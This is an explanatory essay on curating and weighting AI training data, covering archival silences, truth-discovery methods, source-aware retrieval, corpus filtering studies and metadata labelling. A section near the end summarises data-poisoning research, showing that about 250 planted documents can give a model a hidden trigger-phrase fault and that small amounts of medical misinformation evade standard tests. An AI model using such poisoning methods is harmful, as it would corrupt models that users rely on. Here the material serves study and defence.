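Archives are incomplete. Jo and Gebru note that until the 1960s they mostly preserved the documents of governments and social elites. Some gaps are deliberate. At the end of the Second World War, Gestapo officers burned their own files to avoid prosecution. Cook reports that people altered First World War archives to make Field Marshal Haig look less responsible for the slaughter on the Western Front. Archival scholars call such gaps the "silences of the archives". More careful selection doesn't necessarily remove them,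 and Jo and Gebru concede that it can concentrate power in the people who select.

The gaps may be harder to correct in training data. Schellenberg hoped that different archives would make different mistakes, but developers often copy one another. Desai and colleagues give the example of BookCorpus, a collection of books academics assembled to train a model that compared sentences. Google reused it for BERT, an influential language model, and other developers followed. Critics later found problematic content and likely copyright violations in the collection. The academics have stopped distributing BookCorpus, but copies are still available elsewhere. If many models learn from the same few collections, they will probably share the same gaps, and comparing their answers won't reveal what is missing.

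### Can this work for billions of pages?

One objection is that nobody can give a web-scale corpus this much attention. At ten seconds per document, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 5,400 years to look through the Olmo 3 corpus. Jo and Gebru accept that full-time staff and careful documentation would be expensive and suggest that institutions share the cost.

Archivists have never read everything either. They appraise records in groups, such as all the case files of one office. Developers could likewise judge whole sources instead of individual pages. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of eight terabytes drawn from 30 sources, including research papers, books and code. A small team could investigate 30 sources thoroughly. The corpus shows that developers can work with a short list of sources at this scale. It doesn't show that the sources are reliable,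 because its makers chose text that was in the public domain or openly licensed. A single source can also contain work by thousands of authors.

Documenting decisions also scales well, because the work depends on the number of rules rather than the number of pages. Desai and colleagues want developers to explain what they excluded and why, even when they can't release the text. The Pile, an earlier corpus, came with such explanations for some of its exclusions.

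Archivists write guides called finding aids to help readers discover what a collection contains. Search tools can do the same job for a corpus. One lets anyone search the text of ROOTS, a corpus in 59 languages, and another, WIMBD, measures duplication, toxic language and other properties of several corpora. Desai and colleagues also suggest asking the people affected to help define "quality" or "toxicity", and then building those definitions into automatic filters that would be applied to the billions of pages.

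Schellenberg would probably have objected to that last step, since he thought no technique could make appraisal "a mechanical operation". Developers have little alternative when they have billions of pages to sort, but they can still check samples of what their filters discard.

These practices mainly help the people who build and study a corpus. A model doesn't benefit from a carefully kept list of sources unless it can connect each source to its text.

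## How should conflicting reports be weighed against each other?

If a reader knows where each report came from and how often each source is right, probability theory gives an exact rule for combining conflicting reports.

### Adding up independent reports

A source that answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *p*, whichever answer is true, reports yes with probability *p* when the answer is yes and 1 − *p* when the answer is no. A report of yes therefore multiplies the odds of yes (the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a report of no divides them by the same factor.

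If the sources are independent, we can multiply the odds by each source's factor. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each source gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), known as its log-odds, where *p* is the probability that the source is right. From even starting odds, the answer with more total weight is more probable. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other way of combining the reports makes fewer errors on average. This holds if the sources are independent, the starting odds are even and we know how reliable each source is. Berend and Kontorovich consider independence a much more serious restriction than even odds.

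A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is right 10% of the time is as useful as one that is right 90% of the time, because a reader who knows its record can believe the opposite.

Suppose a source that is right 90% of the time disagrees with several that are right 60% of the time. The better source has a factor of 9 (0.9/0.1), and each of the others has a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4).

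| Who opposes the better source | Factors | Probability that the better source is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent sources | 9 against 3.4 | 73% |
| Six independent sources | 9 against 11.4 | 44% |
| Six sources that copied one report | 9 against 1.5 | 86% |

The last row is a numerical version of the historians' rule about copied accounts. A reader who sees only the seven answers can't tell whether the second or the third row applies, and the two rows support opposite answers.

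Sources can also be partly dependent. Two reporters who attend the same press conference may write separate articles that repeat the same false statement. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent votes *N* correlated votes are worth: *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), where *ρ* is the correlation between any two votes. If *ρ* is 0.5, six votes are worth about 1.7 independent votes, and a million are worth less than 2.

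Language models lose much of the benefit of majority voting when their errors overlap. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), three models, each right about 82% of the time, decided how bets on real events had turned out. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.93% of the time. The models tended to fail together, typically because the evidence they retrieved was incomplete or misleading. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

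Many questions have more than two possible answers, which makes agreement stronger evidence because independent sources rarely make the same mistake. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) uses a factor of *np*/(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of possible wrong answers. With five wrong answers, a source that is right 60% of the time has a factor of 7.5 instead of 1.5. Even a source that is right 40% of the time has a factor of 3.3, so its report still counts in favour of its answer. But the formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers, which is untrue when one of them is a popular myth.

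### Scoring sources without an answer key

To use any of these rules, we need to know how reliable each source is, and usually there is no answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had this problem with medical records, where observers make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true answer. Their solution is to alternate between guessing the truth and scoring the observers. In simplified form, it works like this:

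1. Guess the answer to each question, for example by majority vote.
2. Score each observer by how often they agree with the guesses.
3. Guess again, giving more weight to observers with higher scores.
4. Repeat until the scores settle.

The full method uses probabilities instead of firm guesses. It also estimates separate error rates for each true answer, since a doctor may overlook an illness more often than they diagnose one that isn't there.

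The method assumes that observers err independently once we fix the true answer, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls the key assumption, and that most observers are better than chance. Agreement alone cannot establish the second assumption, because the observed reports are equally probable if we reverse every guessed answer and turn every reliability of 90% into 10%. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) handles this with software that starts from a weak assumption that each rater is right about 60% of the time.

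Computer scientists call this kind of method truth discovery when they apply it to websites and databases. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google tried it on 2.8 billion simple facts, such as Barack Obama's nationality, that sixteen programs had extracted from web pages. By default, the team assumed that each source was right 80% of the time, then alternated between estimating which facts were true and how accurate each source was. The programs misread pages more often than the pages were wrong, so the team also estimated the programs' error rates to avoid blaming websites for the programs' mistakes.

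The team scored 119 million pages for accuracy and found that accuracy had little to do with popularity. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were among the top 15% of websites by PageRank, Google's measure of popularity based on links, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. The team also checked 100 high-scoring sites by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who selects pages by popularity, as OpenAI did for WebText, would probably miss many trustworthy sites. However, the scores measure accuracy only on simple facts.

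### When unreliable sources agree

Truth discovery treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so it can fail badly when unreliable sources agree with one another. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava give an example in which five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only source A is right about everyone. D and E both copied C, and E added a mistake.

| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
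|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

With only A, B and C, the method works. A majority vote gives the right employer for everyone except Carey, for whom all three give different answers. On the other four researchers, A agrees with the majority every time, B three times and C twice, so the method picks A's answer for Carey.

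When D and E join the vote, C's answer wins for all five researchers, although it is wrong for three of them. C now appears to be right about all five and A about only two, so the next round gives C even more weight.

To prevent this, the software has to detect the copying, which it does mainly by looking for shared mistakes, as historians do. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time and every question has ten possible wrong answers. If they are independent, they give the same right answer 64% of the time and the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, these figures rise to 77% and 16%. Under the formulas in *Data Fusion*, a shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while a shared wrong answer multiplies them by 40.

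Nobody has labelled which answers are wrong, so Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava estimate the truth, the accuracy of the sources and the copying together. They look for copying from the first round because otherwise a widely copied source can win the first vote, and its mistakes then look like right answers that several sources share.

One test compared ways of resolving conflicts between the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. A majority vote got 71% of the lists right. Weighting the stores by accuracy raised this to 79%. Detecting copying helped more, raising it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. The most copied stores were not especially accurate, and a majority vote among the top ten got only 58% right.

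Copying between sources is often hard to detect. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) point out that a site may copy only some of its material, and that people with the same political beliefs may agree without copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that a method for detecting direct copying may miss cases where several sources copied the same other source. In 2015, Dong and colleagues at Google still considered copy detection across billions of web sources an open problem.

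If most of the sources repeat the same lie, the software may label it true and so fail to count it as a shared mistake. One remedy is to supply some answers from outside. When the Google team used Freebase, a large database of facts, to set its starting scores, the error in its estimates of which claims were true fell by about half. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the team also used Freebase to decide which claims were true in the test.

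### Weighing retrieved documents

A standard RAG system chooses documents by how closely they match the question and ignores who wrote them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) combines RAG with truth discovery in a system called RA-RAG. For each source, a language model answers the question using only that source's documents, or replies that it doesn't know. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, then takes a weighted vote among the four most reliable sources that gave an answer. To set the weights, the team puts 200 other questions to every source and alternates between estimating the correct answers and scoring the sources.

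RA-RAG's weights rise linearly with reliability instead of following the log-odds, but the difference is small when there are many possible answers. With nine sources, one that is right 90% of the time gets 1.6 times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, it would get 1.7 times the weight, assuming eight possible wrong answers.

The hardest test used nine artificial sources, each with documents on 60% of the questions. The reliable sources were right 90% of the time and the adversarial ones 10%. These results are for the small model Llama 2 on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions.

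| Method | Accuracy with one adversarial source | Accuracy with seven |
|---|---|---|
| RA-RAG | 0.738 | 0.552 |
| Weighted vote using the true reliabilities | 0.750 | 0.555 |
| Plain majority vote | 0.744 | 0.312 |
| Ordinary RAG | 0.560 | 0.168 |
| Model without documents | 0.238 | 0.238 |

With seven adversarial sources and two reliable ones, ordinary RAG did worse than using no documents. RA-RAG did far better than a plain majority vote and almost as well as a system given the sources' true reliabilities. Some of its remaining errors were hard to avoid, because for about 16% of the questions neither reliable source had a document.

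However, this test made the adversarial sources fairly easy to identify. Their wrong answers were each picked at random from nine options, so they seldom agreed, whereas the reliable sources often did. If seven websites all gave the same false answer, they would usually win the first vote, and RA-RAG would probably score them as reliable. The result therefore shows only that the method can cope with many bad sources when they aren't coordinated.

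Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real sources by checking their claims against Google News. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, had rated 16.5% of one politician's claims as true, and the estimate was 17.5%. PolitiFact chooses claims that seem to need checking, so the 16.5% isn't the politician's overall record. For an account on X that posts breaking news, the estimate was 66.0%, below the true figure of 73.8%, partly because few other outlets had covered such recent claims. The team concedes that specialised topics may also have too few sources to compare, and that a reliable account can turn unreliable overnight if someone hacks it.

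Scoring types of source by hand is simpler. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) multiply each document's match with the question by a reliability score, which is 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for governments, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. This works even for a source with no track record, if somebody has labelled its type correctly.

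Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested their system on ten health questions and 120 documents, ten of which they had written to be misleading. The share of relevant documents among the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but a document counted as relevant if it was merely on the right topic. The share of misleading documents among the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose for two of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that they set the scores by judgment, ran no significance test, and could not stop someone from putting a respectable label on a misleading document. Their system also does not account for documents copying one another. It only reorders the documents, so the language model still has to resolve any conflicts between them.

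### Should the source count at all?

Some people would object that a model should judge a claim on its merits, whoever makes it. A valid proof is valid regardless of who wrote it, so once we have checked it, the author's record adds nothing. Rejecting an argument because of who made it is also a well-known fallacy. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, the philosopher Michele Loi (2026) calls this view "Platonic" and agrees with it where readers can check a claim directly.

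Loi also gives evidence that the source affects models' judgments when it shouldn't. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, rated the strength of a national-security argument at 0.64 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to College Republicans, a student group, and at 0.36 when the prompt attributed the same text to CODEPINK, an anti-war organisation. A civil-rights argument scored about the same under both names, so the model did not generally favour College Republicans. Because the national-security text was identical, its lower score under CODEPINK's name is hard to defend as a judgment of the argument itself.

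Readers can't check most claims for themselves. If a company reports the result of an internal test, readers have to decide whether to take its word. Loi argues that ignoring the source in such cases throws away evidence. Loi's example is testimony against interest, such as a tobacco executive's admission that smoking is harmful, which may deserve extra weight because of who is making it.

The odds rule shows why a company's admission that its product is dangerous can be much stronger evidence than its assurance that the product is safe. Suppose the company would call the product safe 99% of the time if it were safe and 80% of the time if it were dangerous. Its assurance then multiplies the odds that the product is safe by only about 1.2 (0.99/0.80), while an admission of danger multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 20 (0.20/0.01). A single reliability score would not show this difference,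 which is a good reason to estimate separate error rates, as Dawid and Skene do.

Loi thinks models should believe an apparent admission only if the source really made it and had something real to lose by making it, since admitting a minor weakness is a familiar sales technique.

In a small exploratory audit, Loi found that Claude Sonnet 4 responded in opposite ways when an argument came from an unexpected source. It lowered its rating of an argument for keeping Germany's limit on public debt when the prompt attributed it to a centre-left politician, because the argument seemed inconsistent with her party's views. In another conversation, it raised its rating of an argument for reforming the limit when the prompt attributed it to a fiscal conservative, because his apparent change of mind suggested that he had good reasons. Either response could be sensible, but the model gave no rule for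 choosing between them.

Loi's solution is to separate three questions: whether the argument is good, whether the source is credible on this subject, and whether the source really said it. If CODEPINK seems unlikely to have written an argument about national security, that is a reason to doubt the attribution, not the reasoning. Many documents need more than one kind of judgment. A reader can check the arithmetic in a company's report without knowing anything about the company, but has to consider its record and motives before believing the underlying figures.

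This seems better than ignoring sources, though Loi has not tested whether models can follow it. It also carries a risk of prejudice. To recognise a surprising admission, a model needs some idea of what the source would normally say. If that idea comes from stereotypes instead of the source's record, the model will repeatedly misjudge the same groups.

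## What does filtering the training corpus achieve, and what does it miss?

For the same amount of computing, a model usually does better on tests if its developers filter the corpus first. Filtering can also keep a model from learning a whole subject. It is much less useful against false statements in well-written pages, because the common filters don't check whether the claims are true.

### From web crawl to corpus

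Many developers start with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages collected since 2007. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, turned 96 snapshots of this archive into a corpus called FineWeb. The company then cut FineWeb down to make a second corpus, FineWeb-Edu.

| Step | What the software does | Tokens left |
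|---|---|---|
| Basic cleaning | Extracts the main text, blocks adult sites, keeps English pages, drops very repetitive ones | 36 trillion |
| Deduplication | Keeps one page from each group of near-copies within a snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Heuristics | Applies simple rules about punctuation, line length and repeated lines | 15 trillion |
| Classifier | Keeps pages that score at least 3 out of 5 for educational value | 1.3 trillion |

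To find near-copies, the software breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 short fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one group. For pages with similarity *s*, the probability of this is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 92% when *s* is 0.8 but only about 5% when *s* is 0.5. Deduplication will therefore remove most copies of a press release that 200 sites reprint almost word for word, but it will miss a myth that 200 people retell in their own words.

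The team first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, starting with the newest, but this worked badly. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. The remaining pages were mostly ones that no later snapshot contained, so one explanation is that better pages tend to stay online. The team therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, so the same page can still appear many times in the finished corpus.

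The heuristics are crude but take little compute. One drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and another if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The team tested 16 such rules by training small models on the filtered text, and kept the three that raised test scores most clearly.

In the last step, they used Meta's Llama 3 model to score 460,000 pages for educational value. Running it on every page would have cost too much, so they trained a much smaller classifier to predict its scores.

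In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) built a corpus called DCLM-Baseline in a similar way, from a pool of 240 trillion tokens. They trained a classifier on about 200,000 examples of good text and as many ordinary web pages. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The team kept the 10% of pages that most resembled these examples.

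### What the classifiers score

The instructions for FineWeb-Edu give a page up to five points for covering educational topics, suiting a school curriculum, being coherent and having a clear writing style, but none for accuracy. A tidy worksheet that wrongly says summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun could score very well. Llama 3 wasn't told to look for errors, though it may have marked down some that it recognised.

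The DCLM classifier is even less able to detect a falsehood, because its only inputs are words and pairs of neighbouring words. "The capital of France is Copenhagen" shares four of its five word pairs with "The capital of France is Paris".

Li and colleagues compared several definitions of quality and chose the one that produced the best models, so "quality" here means, in practice, whatever improves test scores. When they used Wikipedia as the example of good text, the model scored 35.7 on a combination of 22 tests, compared with 41.0 when they used the instructions and forum posts. In a smaller comparison, choosing the pages with the highest PageRank gave a score of 26.1, worse than the 27.5 from using no classifier. Human judgements of quality were also of little help.

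This has some connection with truth, because many of the tests are exams and a model has to learn many correct facts to pass them. But a corpus can teach school science well and still contain popular myths that the exams don't cover.

### The gains from filtering

Filtering can improve test scores, sometimes by a large margin. Penedo and colleagues trained identical models with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the score rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it rose from 46% to 57%.

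The choice of filter also affects how well a model scores on tests. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights on about 280 billion tokens. The model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. With more training and some added code and mathematics, the DCLM-Baseline model reached 64%. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66%, but took 6.6 times as much computing power to train.

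A more recent study, *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026), found smaller gains. It grouped similar documents, used a Google model to score a sample from each group, and split any group that contained both good and bad documents. The Google model therefore had to process less than 10% of the text. In models with between 270 million and 4 billion weights, filtering improved average scores by 1% to 5% in relative terms over training for the same time on a random selection. The starting corpora, which included FineWeb, had already been through basic cleaning, so these gains come from the final filtering step alone.

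Strict filtering can help less than light filtering. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) reported experiments with 28 models of 1.5 billion weights, using a classifier that Google had built for its own models to score the text. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of a web corpus improved question answering by 2.5% on average, but removing 54% improved it by only 0.7%.

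The effects of filtering also varied by subject in ways the quality scores did not predict. The classifier rated books among the best text, yet filtering made the models worse at questions about books at every filter setting. It rated academic and biomedical text poorly, but the models' performance on questions in those fields improved most with the mildest filter.

Longpre and colleagues also tried removing toxic text, such as insults and obscenities. Models trained without it wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognising it. The models that recognised it best were trained on a corpus with the *least* toxic pages removed. If misinformation works the same way, removing it could make a model worse at spotting it. Longpre and colleagues did not test this, and a model might still learn about misinformation from articles that debunk it.

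Quality filters also ignore the date of a page, and a statement that was true in 2013 may be false now. Longpre and colleagues found that models did worse when tested on text from years before or after their training corpus, and that fine-tuning on text from the test year did not fully fix this.

### Removing a subject word by word

Filtering works best when the unwanted text is easy to recognise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep a model from learning medicine while leaving its knowledge of biology intact. Medicine was a safe substitute for subjects developers may want to remove, such as how to make biological weapons.

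Researchers trained a classifier to mark individual tokens as medical, instead of deleting whole documents. They then did not train the model to predict those tokens, and in one version they also replaced the tokens with a blank marker. This preserves more of the useful text, since a mostly harmless document may contain only a few unwanted sentences. It also catches passages that a document filter would miss. GPT-2, for instance, learned some French from short quotations in English pages, even though non-English pages had been filtered out.

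Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They measured success by how much computing power an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one did. When medical tokens were blanked out, an ordinary model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train the largest filtered model. When whole documents were filtered out, it needed about 1/30. Both methods worked better as the models got larger.

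The largest filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Attempts to restore the medical knowledge through further training also worked less well on filtered models than on models that a leading method had made to forget it after training. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions more readily than ordinary models did, whereas other models became worse at recognising toxic text after filtering.

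This is a strong result for removing a subject, but it doesn't carry over easily to removing errors. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, while a false claim about a vaccine and its correction use mostly the same words. Deleting everything about vaccines would also remove the correct information that users who ask about them need.

### The case for not filtering

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) argues that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter the training data at all. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. The paper applies his argument to data filtering, suggesting that simpler methods may outperform hand-designed filters as computers get more powerful.

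They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from the pool Li and colleagues had used and made five filtered versions of it.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Pages without much repeated text | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with at least two uses of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
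| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all three filters and some similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Pages from the previous row that survive deduplication and the quality classifier | 2.1% |

They trained models of several sizes on each version and on the raw sample, reusing the same text many times. They then measured how well each model predicted other text from two filtered web corpora and a collection of AI-written documents. These tests should have favoured models trained on the filtered versions, because the test text resembled those versions more closely than it resembled the raw sample.

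The smallest model, with 15 million weights, did worse when trained on the raw sample than on any of the first four filtered versions, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. But for models with 330 million weights or more, the raw sample eventually beat all five filtered versions. The best result overall came from a model with a billion weights trained on the raw sample. This is surprising because the tests were in English, and the English filter had classed nearly three-quarters of the raw text as unsuitable.

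The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on them may have done worse simply because they had too little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of text that passed the filter, and models trained on the raw sample still did better. Results on three question-answering tests were noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

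They also added two kinds of junk to the raw sample, random strings of letters and web pages with the words in random order. Both hurt small models. But models with 330 million weights trained on moderate amounts of scrambled text eventually did better than those trained on the raw sample alone. A scrambled page still shows that "France" and "Paris" tend to appear together. Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models can tell good text from junk and learn from each separately. They prove that this is possible in a much simpler linear model, provided that the inputs from different kinds of text are completely distinct.

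The computing power needed to beat the RefinedWeb version grows quickly with the size of the corpus. A model with a billion weights needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample to do so, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. From experiments with models of up to 7 billion weights, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the whole pool of 240 trillion tokens would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to beat RefinedWeb. That is roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, though they cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ by 2030.

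This projection is uncertain because the full pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample they tested. The projection also compares the pool only with RefinedWeb, not with the stricter DCLM-Baseline, and they didn't test some common practices, such as showing a model the best text last.

Mohri and colleagues' findings are compatible with the gains that Busa-Fekete and colleagues reported, because the two groups studied opposite situations. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained their models on 172 billion tokens, about 4% of the available FineWeb text, so it made sense to pick the best 4%. Mohri and colleagues studied developers who have more computing power than text, and they agree that filtering still matters when computing power is scarce.

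### False text that looks like good text

Mohri and colleagues measured how well models predict text, not whether they are truthful. A model can predict text well by repeating a popular mistake, as in the example of the 70 wrong pages and 30 right ones. They acknowledge this limit, and expect that a model would learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it read so often enough. Among the data that could do harm, they include false text that looks just like high-quality text. Such text also breaks the condition in their proof, because a model can't tell two kinds of text apart if nothing distinguishes them.

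They argue that Common Crawl contains relatively little text of this kind. To check, they searched it for pages containing keywords from MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 contradicted it. In medical genetics, the figures were 2.80 and 0.23, and in world religions, no page contradicted the answer.

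This is reassuring about exam questions, but they call the study very brief, and it covered subjects with rare, easily searchable terms. Few people have a reason to publish falsehoods about medical genetics exams. The balance could be very different for topics where a reader would most want protection, such as miracle diets or a disputed election.

An appendix to the paper shows when a filter would help, assuming that a model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the relevant training text. Suppose a fraction *p* of that text gives the right answer, and let *r* be the fraction of wrong pages the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right pages it keeps. After filtering, the right answer's share is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*). The filter helps only if *r* is below 1, meaning it removes a larger fraction of the wrong pages than of the right ones.

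In the earlier example, *p* is 0.3. A filter that keeps 10% of both kinds of page leaves the right answer at 30%, even though it removes 90% of the pages. If it keeps 10% of the right pages and 5% of the wrong ones, the right answer rises to 46%, which is still a minority. If it keeps 5% of the right pages and 10% of the wrong ones, perhaps because professionals wrote the wrong ones, the right answer falls to 18%.

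The rebuilt GPT-3 filter, which gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores, would have an *r* of about 1 for news. It would make the corpus smaller and perhaps better written, but not noticeably more accurate. Removing spam could still improve accuracy a little if spam pages are wrong more often than others.

### Who decides what counts as quality?

Filters also favour some writers over others. Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of the GPT-3 filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. Articles from schools in richer, better educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The individual effects were small. For example, a doubling of local house prices was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and all the school characteristics together explained only about 14% of the variation in scores.

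Topic made a bigger difference. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, which is a problem if the aim is to keep good evidence, because eyewitnesses usually write in the first person. On essays from an English exam, the filter's scores depended far more on which question the student had answered than on the examiners' marks.

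FineWeb-Edu contains relatively more text about education and history than FineWeb, and less about business, entertainment and travel. Penedo and colleagues measured how well models predicted different kinds of text using perplexity, where lower is better. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb lowered perplexity on pages about nutrition from 10.1 to 8.5. But it raised perplexity on Reddit posts from 24 to 30, on a set of tweets in African American English from 247 to 575, and on a comparable set of tweets by white Americans from 99 to 192. A model that is worse at predicting how people talk online may also be worse at recognising a joke on a forum.

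Gururangan and colleagues conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because any definition of good text favours some people's language. They want developers to explain their choices of text, much as archivists do.

A developer can also rewrite the corpus, which gives much more control than filtering it. In June 2025 Elon Musk announced that his company xAI would use its own model, Grok, to rewrite the whole body of human knowledge, correcting errors and adding what was missing, and then train a new model on the result. An advantage of rewriting is that a model could correct one false sentence and leave the rest of a page or passage alone, whereas a filter has to keep or drop all of it.

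However, it would also replace many authors with one. Grok could introduce the same error or political slant into thousands of documents. These would look like independent sources that agree, and the next model would have no way to detect their shared origin. The same problem exists whichever company does the rewriting, though it matters more if the company's owner has strong public views on the disputed subjects.

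### Can a corpus stay clean?

Even a careful developer may miss a small number of documents that somebody has planted in the corpus, an attack that researchers call data poisoning. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many planted documents it takes to give a model a hidden fault. They chose a fault that was harmless in itself. The model wrote gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and otherwise behaved normally.

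Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison every model they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The attack failed with 100 documents. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the corpus, which would make large models hard to poison. The largest model in the study was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a similar fault.

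Adding more good text is therefore a poor defence. Filtering could work better, but it would have to catch nearly all the planted documents, because their effect depends on how many remain. The study does not show how well filters would do this, since the researchers put the documents directly into the training data. Nor does it show that 250 false articles could change what a model says about a real subject. A model may have read thousands of pages about a vaccine, whereas it has no competing evidence about a meaningless trigger phrase.

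In another 2025 study, published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training corpus with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful medical answers, yet they scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests. A developer who judged the corpus by test scores, as was done for FineWeb and DCLM, would not have noticed the harm.

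Restricting a corpus to trusted sources reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Trusted websites can publish mistakes, and some let strangers edit or comment. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their percentage of the data.

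These results are consistent with the finding that large models tolerate junk, because planted documents all push a model towards the same answer and random junk doesn't. The damage may also affect so few questions that it barely changes the average prediction score that Mohri and colleagues used.

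## Does labelling training documents work better than deleting them?

Models often learn faster when their training documents are labelled, and in some direct comparisons labelling worked better than deleting. But these experiments mostly measured general ability and rarely tested whether the model prefers true claims to false ones.

### How a label works

Suppose the corpus includes the joking comment about putting glue on pizza. Ordinary training uses only the comment, while metadata conditioning puts a label such as "URL: reddit.com" before it and trains the model to predict the comment given that label. Developers often don't train the model to predict the label itself.

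Without a label, the model has to infer the source from the text. *Steerable by Design* (2026) expresses this as a formula, in which *x* is the text so far and *f* is a possible source:

*p*(next token | *x*) = Σ *p*(next token | *x*, *f*) · *p*(*f* | *x*), summed over the sources *f*

The model averages its predictions for each source, weighted by how probable that source is. Suppose a recipe has reached the words "to stop the cheese sliding off, add some", and the next word is "glue" 2% of the time on a joke forum and 0.01% of the time in a cookbook. If the two sources are equally probable, the model should give "glue" a probability of about 1%. Labelling the text as coming from a cookbook reduces this to 0.01%.

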